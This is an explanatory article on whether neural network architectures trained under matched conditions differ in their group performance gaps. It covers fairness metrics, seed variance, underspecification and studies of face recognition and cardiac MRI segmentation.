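# Do Different Architectures Trained the Same Way Show Different Biases? Evidence and Consequences for Reporting a Single Metric

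## What does it mean to train two architectures identically and compare their biases?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a name or a score, through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Networks that score people, or pictures of people, are often more accurate for some groups than for others, and researchers call a systematic difference of this kind a bias. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* that bias depends on the design of the network as well as on the training data, where most researchers had long looked for the cause. They trained face recognition networks of 29 designs on the same two collections of photographs and found that the gap in performance between men and women varied by design.

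Findings like this one prompt two claims. The first is that architectures trained alike differ in bias. The second is that a single score computed over the whole test set, such as overall accuracy, therefore misleads anyone who uses it to choose between models. The second claim mostly doesn't depend on the first. If every architecture had the same large gap between groups, overall accuracy would still not show it. Training can also produce many models with equal test scores that behave differently in other respects (a condition known as underspecification), so two models with the same architecture may treat a group differently.

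### Architecture, configuration and seed

A network's architecture is the layers it has and how they connect. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and two networks with the same architecture can have quite different weights.

Convolutional networks, for years the standard design for images, slide a small grid of weights across the picture. The same weights apply at every position, each result depends only on a small neighborhood of pixels, and later layers combine these neighborhoods into larger ones. The transformer came from language processing. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images by cutting each picture into squares 16 pixels on a side, so a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes a sequence of 196 squares. The network turns each square into a list of numbers and adds a code for its position. In each layer, a step called self-attention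 then computes for every square a weighted mixture of information from all the others.

A convolutional network has built-in assumptions that neighboring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, while a vision transformer has to learn most spatial relations from the data. Researchers call a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well an inductive bias. This differs from bias against a group, though it might well produce it. The built-in assumptions are not indispensable. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), transformers that took in individual pixels, with no built-in notion of nearness, gave better results than versions that kept it.

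How much the assumptions help depends on how much data there is. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures without strong regularization (measures that keep a network from memorizing its examples). With 14 million to 300 million pictures, they matched or outperformed the convolutional networks. Training both architectures on the same data can therefore still favor one of them, and a comparison of group gaps on one dataset may not hold on a larger one.

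Training itself is a loop. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, write it in a form that separates its ingredients:

fₜ = A(fₜ₋₁, D, ξ, r, t)

Here fₜ is the network after t passes through the data, A is the learning algorithm, D is the training data, and ξ is the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. The number r controls how the data are shuffled before each pass. The starting network f₀ usually has random weights. Within a pass, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples, computes the error in the network's outputs, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next batch.

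The training configuration is everything a developer sets before training except the architecture. It includes the data, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the learning rate (how large those changes are), the number of passes through the data, and any augmentation, such as randomly flipping images. It also includes the starting weights, or the rule for drawing them.

The random seed determines the parts of training that the configuration leaves to chance. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) describes it as a number that initializes a pseudorandom number generator, a routine whose output looks random but repeats exactly from the same start. On the same machine and software, the same seed gives the same starting weights, order of examples and random flips. Two such runs would produce identical models if nothing else were random, as *Non-Determinism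 in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) points out, but usually something else is. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the sum very slightly because computers round. PyTorch, a leading software library for neural networks, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds, according to its documentation (*Reproducibility*, 2026).

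These slight differences grow during training. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier twice with every source of randomness held fixed, but in the second run they changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the training data, the two accuracies were more than ten points apart. The final accuracies were 90.0% and 90.12%, but models with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. When Summers and Dinneen let all the random sources vary, pairs of finished models disagreed on about one test image in ten. The low-level variation has no seed, so developers can only switch it off, which reduced speed by about 15% in the library they tested.

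A shared seed means even less across architectures. The two models have different numbers and arrangements of weights, so the same seed cannot initialize them identically. They may also see the training examples in a different order unless the programmer seeds the shuffling separately. Training each architecture once with "seed 0" therefore gives one random sample of its possible results.

### Three meanings of "identical"

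When researchers write that they trained models identically, they may mean that the models shared the same data, the same data and hyperparameters, or everything except the seed. Studies of architecture and bias differ in which of these they achieve.

Dooley and colleagues held the data fixed but varied the training settings. They trained each of their 29 architectures with its published optimizer and learning rate, then with two standard optimizers at that same learning rate, then with the same two at common learning rates. They combined these settings with three versions of the "head", the final layer and error function of a face recognition network. That came to 355 runs, between 9 and 13 per architecture. Picking out the best runs therefore mixes the effect of the design with the effect of the settings, and their research question covers both. They had a decent reason to vary the settings,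 since a single recipe would have handicapped some of the designs. On one of the two datasets, the architecture Xception65 reached its best trade-offs between error and bias with one head, while Inception-ResNet reached its best with the other two.

Equal hyperparameters remove that mixture and bring back the handicap, unless someone checks for it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers and convolutional networks with one optimizer, Adam, although convolutional networks usually get a different one, and they confirmed that Adam worked slightly better for the convolutional networks in their setting. (They were comparing accuracy, not bias.)

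Comparing architectures is also harder when the models do not start from random weights. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models, which learn from human preferences to score other models' answers. They used identical data and hyperparameters but started some reward models from Llama and others from Gemma, two families of language models from different companies, so only the last stage of training was the same. Llama and Gemma differ in their earlier training data as well as their design, so a difference between the finished reward models need not come from the architecture. Christian and colleagues trace the differences they found to the pretrained models and do not attribute them to architecture.

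Some studies fall between the categories. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared four networks that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. All four used the same dataset, the same optimizer, and the same split of students into training and test sets. But the paper gives no learning rates, and each run stopped according to its own results on held-out students, so the number of passes through the data could differ. One network, AKT, also received the identity of each question as well as the skill it tests, while the other three received only the skill.

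Runs that differ only in the random seed all use a single architecture. Ganesh and colleagues trained one small network 50 times on census data, with the same settings and the same split. They also describe 25 copies of the language model BERT that another group had similarly trained from scratch. Such runs cannot reveal an effect of architecture, but they are needed to tell whether two architectures differ more than two copies of the same architecture do. A strict comparison would give both architectures the same configuration, run each with many seeds, and compare their average gaps.

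### Measuring the gap between groups

A subgroup is a part of the test population that shares some attribute, such as sex, race, age or income. The simplest measure is the accuracy gap between two subgroups a and b:

accuracy gap = |accuracy(a) − accuracy(b)|

It is the difference between the shares of each group that the model gets right. Worst-group performance drops the comparison and keeps the lowest score:

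worst-group accuracy = min over groups of accuracy(g)

This is the accuracy that members of the worst-served group actually get.

Other measures look at the kind of decision. Suppose the model predicts 1 or 0, where 1 might stand for "will repay the loan". The demographic parity difference compares how often each group receives a 1, whatever the truth:

demographic parity difference = max over groups of P(prediction = 1) − min over groups of P(prediction = 1)

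In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) objected to equal rates of this kind as a standard of fairness. A lender could meet the standard by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, and a perfect predictor would fail it if the groups repaid at different rates. In Dang and colleagues' larger dataset, students eligible for free school meals, a proxy for poverty, answered 52.9% of questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for the rest, so a perfect model would show a difference of 0.071. The four networks showed differences of 0.110 to 0.116, and only the excess over 0.071 can count against them.

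Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead, which takes the truth into account. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real 1s that the model predicts as 1, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real 0s that it wrongly predicts as 1, and both should be equal across groups. The usual summary takes the worse of the two failures:

equalized odds difference = max(largest TPR gap, largest FPR gap)

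It measures the gap between the groups on whichever of the two types of error separates them more. Ganesh and colleagues use a variant that averages the two gaps.

Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation of an open-source toolkit, works through 18 predictions for people in three groups. Counted by group, they look like this:

| Group | People | Predicted 1 | Real 1s predicted 1 | Real 0s predicted 1 | Correct |
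|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| b | 6 | 3 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 4 |
| c | 8 | 4 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 3 |

The model predicts 1 for three quarters of group a and for half of b and c, so the demographic parity difference is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. True positive rates run from 0.4 in group c to 0.6 in group b, a gap of 0.2. False positive rates run from 0 in group b to 1 in group a, a gap of 1. The equalized odds difference is the larger of these two gaps, 1.0, which is the highest possible value. It is calculated from only three people, two in group a and one in group b. Overall accuracy is 8 of 18, or 44%, and a reader could not tell from that figure that accuracy in group a is 25%. The same predictions can look moderately unequal or as unequal as possible, depending on the measure, and the choice of measure can also change which of two models looks worse.

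Many models output a score instead of a 1 or 0, and the user picks a threshold above which the score counts as a 1. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The curve that plots one against the other over all thresholds is the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen real 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real 0, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For two groups:

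AUC gap = AUC(a) − AUC(b)

This shows whether the model ranks cases better within one group than within the other. It has a blind spot. If the model does better for group a at strict thresholds and better for group b at lenient ones, the curves cross and the differences cancel. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, proposed ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, to prevent this:

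ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROCₐ(x) − ROC_b(x)| dx

where ROC(x) is a group's true positive rate at the false positive rate x. It is the total area between the two curves, whichever lies on top. If one curve runs 0.1 above the other over half the range and 0.1 below it over the rest, the AUC gap is zero and ABROCA is 0.1. Crossings do happen. In an online business course that Gardner and colleagues examined, the curves of one dropout model for men and women met at four points and enclosed an area of 0.043.

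Because ABROCA takes absolute values, it can never be smaller than the size of the AUC gap, and random fluctuations in the two curves add to it where they would partly cancel in the gap. Borchers and Baker (2024) measured this effect by simulation in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*. They drew two groups from populations with exactly the same ROC curve, so the true ABROCA was zero. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 people in the test set, 0.04 with 500, and still 0.03 with 1,000.

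## How can models with the same overall score treat groups differently?

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies in the separate groups, weighted by group size:

overall accuracy = Σ over groups of (share of g in the test set) × accuracy(g)

If a test covers 1,000 people, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, two models can each be right about 900 people and score 90% overall but differ in how accurate they are for each group. Model 1 might be right about 828 people in A (92%) and 72 in B (72%), a gap of 20 points. Model 2 might be right about 810 in A and 90 in B, which is 90% in both groups. Model 1 is 18 points less accurate than model 2 for group B, but its 2-point advantage for group A offsets this in the total because A is nine times as large.

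How much the total can hide depends on the sizes. At 90% overall, two groups of equal size can be at most 20 points apart, since the better one can't exceed 100%. With 900 and 100 people the gap could be 100 points: a model that was right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B would also score 90%. (A small group's accuracy also tends to move more from one random seed to the next.)

This shows only that there is room for such differences. Training might still return much the same model every time.

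### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that training and testing often don't single out one model. In their account, training searches a set of possible models, F, for one with a low expected error on data like the training data. F* is the subset of F whose error is close to the lowest. The procedure is underspecified if F* contains many distinct models that training could return. An ordinary test can't be used to choose among them, because it measures the same error on fresh examples from the same source, and their scores are practically equal.

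D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 fits those counts as well as a β of 0.4 with a D of 10, since both give 0.3, but the forecasts diverge later. In their simulation, two fits that matched the observed cases equally well gave peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and which fit the search found depended on where it started.

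A flaw built into the data should produce the same defect in all well-trained models. Doctors sometimes draw in ink around a skin lesion they suspect is cancerous, and a network trained on such pictures can use the ink to predict cancer. The doctor may have known things that the picture doesn't show, so the best-scoring model has to use the ink. Under underspecification, by contrast, F* may well contain a model without the defect, but nothing in the procedure selects it. Retraining with a new seed helps distinguish the two cases, because a defect that appears in only some runs can't be one that the data impose.

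D'Amour and colleagues ran this check on several systems, including one that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They made ten copies that differed only in the random initialization of fine-tuning, the last training stage, and scored them by camera type. The ten AUCs varied more on 287 images from a camera not used in training than on the 3,712 images of the standard test set, and by more than the smaller sample would explain (one-sided p = 0.007). A camera is not a social group, though a clinic may photograph all its patients with the same camera.

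The result for skin type is weaker. Ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions varied more in their accuracy on skin types II and IV of the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), than in their overall accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues then shuffled the skin types across the images to see how much variation small samples alone would produce. The variation was consistent with chance for types II, III and V (p = 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42), but less so for type IV, which had 798 images (p = 0.03). Four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 11% of the time, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

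In larger experiments on language, they trained BERT, a transformer language model, five times from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each of the five 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 models were right between 96.0% and 96.5% of the time. The researchers then used sentences in which the pronoun might refer to someone with a stated profession. They measured how much the pronoun's gender shifted each model's probabilities and correlated that shift with the percentage of women in the profession. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of models, so changing the seed of one architecture varied the correlation about as much as changing the type of model. On a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

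These figures measure reliance on a stereotype, not a gap in accuracy between men and women. The rank correlation between a model's test accuracy and its reliance on gender was only 0.08 for pronouns and 0.21 for sentence similarity. As far as reliance on gender is concerned, picking the most accurate of the 100 models would therefore have been close to picking one at random.

Only one of the deep-learning case studies also varied the architecture. It trained three kinds of recurrent network, which read a record step by step, to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, using five random seeds for each kind. The 15 models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the main measure, normalized area under the precision-recall curve. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed laboratory tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, the scores fell and spread out,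 and both the kind of network and the seed affected how much each score fell. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that one result on such a test describes one trained model, and that comparing architectures requires several seeds of each.

The standard test set for skin conditions already contained the skin types, so the developer could calculate each group's accuracy by breaking down the average. But the original retinal test set had no images from one camera, so no breakdown of it would have shown how the models handled that camera.

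### How inductive bias selects a solution

When many solutions fit the training data equally well, chance and inductive bias determine which one training reaches. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) observed inductive bias directly by building training sets in which several cues predicted the label perfectly. For example, all the faces in one class might share an ethnicity, gender and age band, while all the faces in the other class differed from them on all three. A network could classify every training example correctly using any one of these cues. The researchers then tested it on faces where the cues pointed to different classes, which revealed the cue it had used.

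Scimeca and colleagues trained a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer, ten times each with different starting weights. On faces, all three relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. On simple drawings, all three relied mainly on color, although the convolutional network also picked up some scale, shape and orientation. The researchers explain the shared order by how short a description each cue allows. Far more weight settings produce a rule with a short description than a long one, so training is more likely to end at a short one, a tendency called simplicity bias.

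*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case in which networks relied on only the simplest feature. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks learned from data with several features that predicted the label equally well. Scrambling the simplest feature cut the AUC to about 0.5, no better than guessing, while scrambling all the others left it at 1.00.

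So a strong inductive bias can lead different architectures to rely on the same cue. If the simplest cue is skin color, switching from a convolutional network to a transformer may not help.

But the bias is stronger in some networks than in others. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces it to the ReLU, a function between layers that sets negative values to zero. Replacing the ReLU with other functions led to more complex solutions, which did better on tables of data and on tasks with misleading shortcuts. On images, the best replacements were nearly identical to the standard functions.

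*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of fully connected layers. The label depended on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contained an odd or even number of ones, a rule that gets harder as the input gets longer. Transformers performed better than perceptrons with noisy labels but worse on complex rules. If one group's outcomes followed a simple but noisy rule and another's followed a complex one, the two architectures might therefore favor different groups. The comparison was not equal, though, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, a lower learning rate, and regularization that the perceptron lacked.

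The data can matter more than either architecture. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, drew handwritten digits with textures that matched the digit more or less often during early training, then tested small networks on digits with the wrong texture:

| Texture matched the digit in early training | Convolutional network | Attention network |
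|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | 63.3% correct | 95.4% correct |
| Always | 3.2% correct | 48.0% correct |

Both networks lost around half their accuracy or more when the texture became fully reliable, and the architecture affected how much they lost. In a similar task with drawn shapes, the convolutional network and the transformer ended close together, at 5.6% and 3.8%. Park and colleagues warn against using their results to rank architectures in general.

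### Difficulty amplification

In these experiments a misleading cue competes with the intended one. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, removed that competition. They made the groups equal in size and left no association between group and label, so the usual explanations for a gap fell away. Then they compared two quantities for an easier group α and a harder group β:

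expected gap = accuracy on α after training on α alone − accuracy on β after training on β alone

observed gap = accuracy on α after training on both − accuracy on β after training on both

The amplification factor k is the observed gap divided by the expected gap. If k is above 1, training on both groups together widens the gap between them, an effect Bell and Sagun call difficulty amplification.

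In their main experiment, Bell and Sagun sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-100 into broad categories. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, could tell flowers from aquatic mammals almost perfectly but had much more trouble telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. They treated the easy pair as one group and the hard pair as another, then combined them into a single two-way classification task, with one category from each pair in each class. The network learned the easy group faster. It eventually classified every training picture in both groups correctly, but on new pictures the accuracy gap between the groups was wider than when each pair was trained separately, mostly because accuracy on the hard group was lower.

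They repeated this with 30 combinations of pairs and estimated k by regression. It was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, an early and much smaller convolutional network. A 10-point gap from separate training would therefore become about 12 points with ResNet-18 and about 8 with LeNet.

The simpler models, which amplified less, all had poor overall accuracy, and Bell and Sagun suggest that they may just have done equally badly on everyone. LeNet's lower amplification therefore doesn't make it the fairer choice. The comparison shows that amplification varies with the architecture, but it doesn't give an example of two architectures with the same overall score and different gaps. It still matters for model selection because the models that a developer would pick for average accuracy were the ones that amplified.

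Other choices changed k within a single architecture. Making ResNet-18 wider lowered k almost to 1. k peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then settled a little above 1, so stopping early can leave a larger gap. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, had almost no effect, but penalizing how sharply the output changes with the input brought k below 1.

Bell and Sagun also tested real groups. They trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from faces in FairFace, a collection of photographs annotated with perceived race, after equalizing group sizes and age distributions. The network did worst on faces annotated as black, and the gap was larger than separate training predicted in all but one of the comparisons with other groups. Compared with faces annotated as white, the gaps were smaller than predicted. On Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the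 world, the network did worse than expected on the poorest quarter of households relative to each of the other quarters. This result is harder to interpret because the mix of objects differed between income groups and the network used features learned from other pictures. Neither test compared architectures.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) later derived the effect mathematically in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, using a simplified network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Their formulas predict amplification in balanced data without misleading cues, as in the experiments. Models with more parameters than training examples generally amplified the gap, and smaller models generally reduced it. The effects were largest when the number of parameters or input features was close to the number of examples. Some gaps persisted no matter how large the model became.

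The theory doesn't match all the experiments. It predicts that amplification in large models rises with training time and then levels off, but Bell and Sagun saw it fall again after an early peak. Training on both groups can also help the worse-off one. Subramonian and colleagues trained convolutional networks on colored digits after flipping 5% of the labels for red digits and 25% for green ones. Models trained separately on each color differed widely in accuracy, but a model trained on both colors was about equally accurate on each, because what it learned from the red digits carried over to the green.

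### Gaps that come from the data

Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, approached the question from the side of the data. They built an artificial population of two groups, each a cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. Each cloud has its own center and spread, and each group has a linear rule that assigns its labels. A single linear classifier then learns from the mixture without being told who belongs to which group. As the number of points n and the number of dimensions d grow in a fixed ratio, its behavior settles down to a handful of numbers that solve a system of equations, so the researchers could calculate each group's accuracy exactly. They measured the gap as a ratio:

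disparate impact = accuracy on group + / accuracy on group −

and treated values below 0.8 as high bias.

If the two groups follow different rules, one linear classifier can't be perfect for both, and it does better on the larger group, as one would expect. But a gap also appeared when the rules were identical and the classifier could in principle have learned them, if the groups differed in size and membership was correlated with the label. This gap was worse with little data. A group with a wide spread also needs more examples than a compact one, so the classifier did worse on the more varied group even when the groups were the same size, and it could do better on a compact group that made up only 10% of the data.

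Training a separate classifier for each group often gave worse results for the smaller group. If the groups' rules were similar enough and the dataset was not too small, the smaller group benefited from the larger group's examples.

These gaps hold for a single linear classifier that isn't given group membership, but the data don't force them on every model. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also trained two linked networks, one per group, with a penalty that pulled their weights toward each other. At the right penalty strength, this removed much of the gap without hurting the larger group, though the linked networks used group information that the single classifier lacked.

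*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into three parts: noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error of the best possible prediction from the available inputs, which no model can remove because those inputs don't fully determine the outcome. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error that arises when a model's typical prediction differs from the best one, for instance because the model is too simple. Variance is the error that arises because predictions change with the training sample. The gap between two groups is the absolute value of the sum of their differences in the three parts.

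For a yes-or-no outcome, a short calculation shows what the noise does. Let η be the chance that the best prediction for a given person is wrong. If 70% of patients with a certain record survive, the best prediction is survival and η is 0.3. Any model's chance of error for that person is

error = η + (1 − 2η) × (chance that the model departs from the best prediction)

A model's error rate ranges from 30% if it always makes the best prediction to 70% if it never does. The first term, the error that remains even with the best predictions, is the same for every model, so it cancels when we compare the gaps of two architectures. Where η is 0.5, the second term is zero, so every architecture does equally well on average.

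If η averages 10% in group A and 25% in group B, the best possible model has a gap of 15 points. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can reach an expected gap of zero only by using additional information or by departing from the best predictions. In this example, departing from them would mean making more errors in A. Wang, Gao and He (2023) similarly distinguish discrimination inherent in the data distribution from discrimination that comes from decisions in building the model, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*.

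Two architectures share this limit only if they receive the same information, and not all four networks in Dang and colleagues' education study did. The limit also depends on treating the recorded labels as correct, so it gives no protection if they are unfair.

### Where architectures should differ and where they should agree

The part of a performance gap between groups that comes from noise in the data should be similar across architectures. If hospital records contain less information about the health of one group than of another, every network trained on those records will tend to do worse on that group, and the remedy is to record more about that group's health. Gaps should also be largely similar across architectures when one cue is both much simpler than the rest and highly reliable in the training data, as color was in Scimeca and colleagues' drawings.

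Gaps between groups should differ across architectures when several rules fit about equally well and none is clearly the simplest, or when one group needs a more complex rule than another and there are too few examples to learn it reliably. Architectures differ in which rules they learn readily and in how much their predictions change with the training sample, so in these cases their gaps can differ even when their overall scores match. But the models may still share many errors, which limits how far their gaps can diverge. Bell and Sagun ranked pairs of categories by difficulty for ten models, and the rankings correlated positively between every two models, though much less for some than for others.

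Knowing the mechanism isn't enough to predict which architecture will have the smaller gap on a given dataset. Bell and Sagun tried to predict the difficulty of a pair from the distance between its two average images, but the distance explained only about 6% of the variation (R² = 0.058). Matching an architecture to a dataset still relies largely on trial and error, according to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026).

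The amount of training data should matter too. As the training set grows, variance shrinks and a sufficiently flexible network should get closer to the best prediction, so two such architectures with the same inputs should move toward the same gap between groups. A difference between architectures found with a few thousand training examples may therefore be much smaller with a few million.

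## What do experiments on images show about architecture and group gaps?

The largest of these experiments is on face identification. An identification system turns each photograph into a list of numbers, its features, and looks for the stored photograph whose features lie closest. Dooley and colleagues trained their 29 architectures for this task on gender-balanced parts of two collections, CelebA (over 200,000 photographs of 10,177 people) and VGGFace2 (3.1 million photographs of 9,131 people). They defined the error as the share of test photographs whose closest match shows someone else. To compare men and women they mainly used rank disparity:

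rank of a photograph = number of photographs of other people that lie closer to it than any photograph of the same person

rank disparity = |average rank for men − average rank for women|

A correct identification has rank 0, and if three photographs of other people come before one of the right person, the rank is 3. Rank disparity therefore depends on how badly the system misses as well as how often. It has no upper limit, so a few badly misplaced photographs can change it a lot.

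Among models with an error below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2. If these are ordinary linear correlations, error accounts for about 1% and 8% of the variation in disparity, so a developer who picked a model for its low error would have learned little about its gap between men and women. The very best models on VGGFace2 were an exception, with both low error and low disparity. The number of parameters did not predict disparity either.

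These correlations cover runs that differ in both training settings and architecture, so they don't show that architecture is the reason error and disparity diverge.

### A search for fairer architectures

Dooley and colleagues then tried to design a better network. They started from DPN (Dual Path Network), a convolutional design that had the lowest error on both datasets. DPN repeats a block of three operations. For each operation, they allowed a convolution over a window 1, 3 or 5 pixels wide, with a rescaling step before it, after it or not at all. That gives nine versions of each operation and 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 architectures. They used a program called SMAC to search for combinations of architecture, head, optimizer and learning rate with both low error and low disparity. The search found three candidates on CelebA and one on VGGFace2. They retrained these candidates and the best existing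 networks with three seeds each.

On CelebA, the three new networks had errors of 3.2% to 4.1% and rank disparities of 1.96 to 2.27. Both their errors and their disparities were lower than those of every existing network with an error below 10%. On VGGFace2, the new network had an error of 3.66% and a disparity of 0.23, compared with 3.56% and 0.27 for DPN. DPN was therefore slightly more accurate, although Dooley and colleagues write in their abstract that their models beat all other high-performing architectures on accuracy and fairness.

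The new network was still far from treating men and women equally. Its accuracy on VGGFace2 was 96.3%, with a gap of 3.0 points between the sexes. Combined with the reported ratio of the two error rates, that gap implies an error rate of about 2.2% for men and 5.2% for women. Two other search methods found networks with higher overall error and higher rank disparity, but both networks did better on the ratio of women's errors to men's, one slightly and the other clearly.

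### Is the bias inherent to the architecture?

Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves", and some of their evidence supports this. The search optimized only for the gap between men and women, yet the new networks also had smaller gaps by race and by age on two other collections of faces. They also cite earlier work in which face recognition networks with random, untrained weights already had biases like those of trained ones. Such a bias can't come from the training data, but it could come from the test photographs. If pictures of women resembled one another more in pose or lighting, even an untrained network would probably confuse more of them.

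The main experiment can't settle how architecture affects group gaps, because Dooley and colleagues ran each combination of architecture and settings with only one seed. They ran only the top performers with three seeds, and the results for some of those, including VoVNet and DenseNet, varied widely between seeds.

The designs with the best trade-offs between error and disparity also changed with the dataset. On CelebA, versions of DPN, TNT, ReXNet, VoVNet and ResNet had runs for which no other run had both lower error and lower disparity. On VGGFace2, only versions of DPN and ReXNet did. If the bias depended on the architecture alone, we would expect more overlap.

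Dooley and colleagues also combined their CelebA networks with an older remedy, which randomly changes some training labels of the group with the higher accuracy. In one network this cut the rank disparity from 2.18 to 0.03, which they report as a 98.9% improvement on the best existing network. In the other two it raised the disparity from 2.27 to 5.46 and from 1.96 to 4.50. The architectures of the first two networks differ only in whether the block rescales before or after a convolution, though the search also gave each network its own training settings. Chance may explain much of this inconsistency, since the difference between two averages can happen to fall near zero.

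The experiment does support a narrower claim. Combinations of architecture and settings can have similar error but quite different group gaps, and searching over both architecture and settings can find better combinations than the standard ones.

### Changing the mix of the training data

Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation into the impact of deep learning model choice*, varied the training data in steps and repeated every step with four models. The task was to mark the chambers and muscle of the heart in magnetic resonance scans from UK Biobank, a British health study. They scored each result with the Dice coefficient:

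Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A is the region an expert outlined, and B is the region the model marked. The score is 1 if the two regions match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap.

Each training set had 176 people. In the first series, the share of women rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, with equal numbers of Black and White people. The second series varied the share of Black people in the same way, with equal numbers of women and men. The researchers matched the groups for age to within a year and tested every model on 84 people, half of them women and half of them Black. The table gives the differences in median Dice score, multiplied by 100. A positive number means the model did better on men or on White people.

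| Model | Men − women, trained on 0% women | 50% women | 100% women | White − Black, trained on 0% Black people | 50% Black | 100% Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 3.1 | −3.3 | −7.4 |
| U-Net | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 8.8 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Swin-Unet | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 18 | −2.1 | −4.8 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.4 | −0.8 | −2.7 |

The race gap depended far more on the mix of the training data than the sex gap did. U-Net did better on men even when trained only on women, so a shortage of women in the training data can't be the whole cause. The men were taller and heavier on average, and an outline that is one pixel off lowers the Dice score more for a small heart than for a large one. That might explain part of the gap, but it doesn't explain why nnU-Net had almost none. All four models did worse on Black people when the training set included none,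 and better on them when it was balanced.

Lee and colleagues point out that U-Net did worse than nnU-Net in the sex experiment but better in the race experiment. U-Net had a clear sex gap while nnU-Net had no significant one at any training mix, but nnU-Net had more significant race gaps. nnU-Net's race gap was larger than U-Net's at three of the five mixes. U-Net's was almost three times as large as nnU-Net's when the training set included no Black people, and still slightly larger when 25% of the set was Black.

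The paper also overstates one contrast. As the training mix changed, the median score for Black people moved over a range of 0.21 in Swin-Unet and 0.048 in DeepLabv3+. Lee and colleagues call this a 9.1-fold difference, but 0.21 divided by 0.048 is 4.4. (Dividing by 0.023, the range for White people, gives 9.1.)

All four models used the same data, augmentation and type of optimizer. Otherwise each model kept the settings earlier papers had recommended for it. nnU-Net trained for 500 passes through the data, DeepLabv3+ for 250 and the other two for 150. Learning rates ranged from 0.001 to 0.01, and the error functions differed too. Only Swin-Unet, the one transformer, started from pretrained weights, so its 18-point gap may come from its attention layers, its pretraining or its settings. Lee and colleagues report no repeat runs with other random seeds.

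U-Net and nnU-Net have much the same architecture, because nnU-Net builds on U-Net. It adds features such as averaging over several networks and a clean-up step for the marked regions. The most striking contrast in the study is between these two systems, and the additions or the training settings probably produced it.

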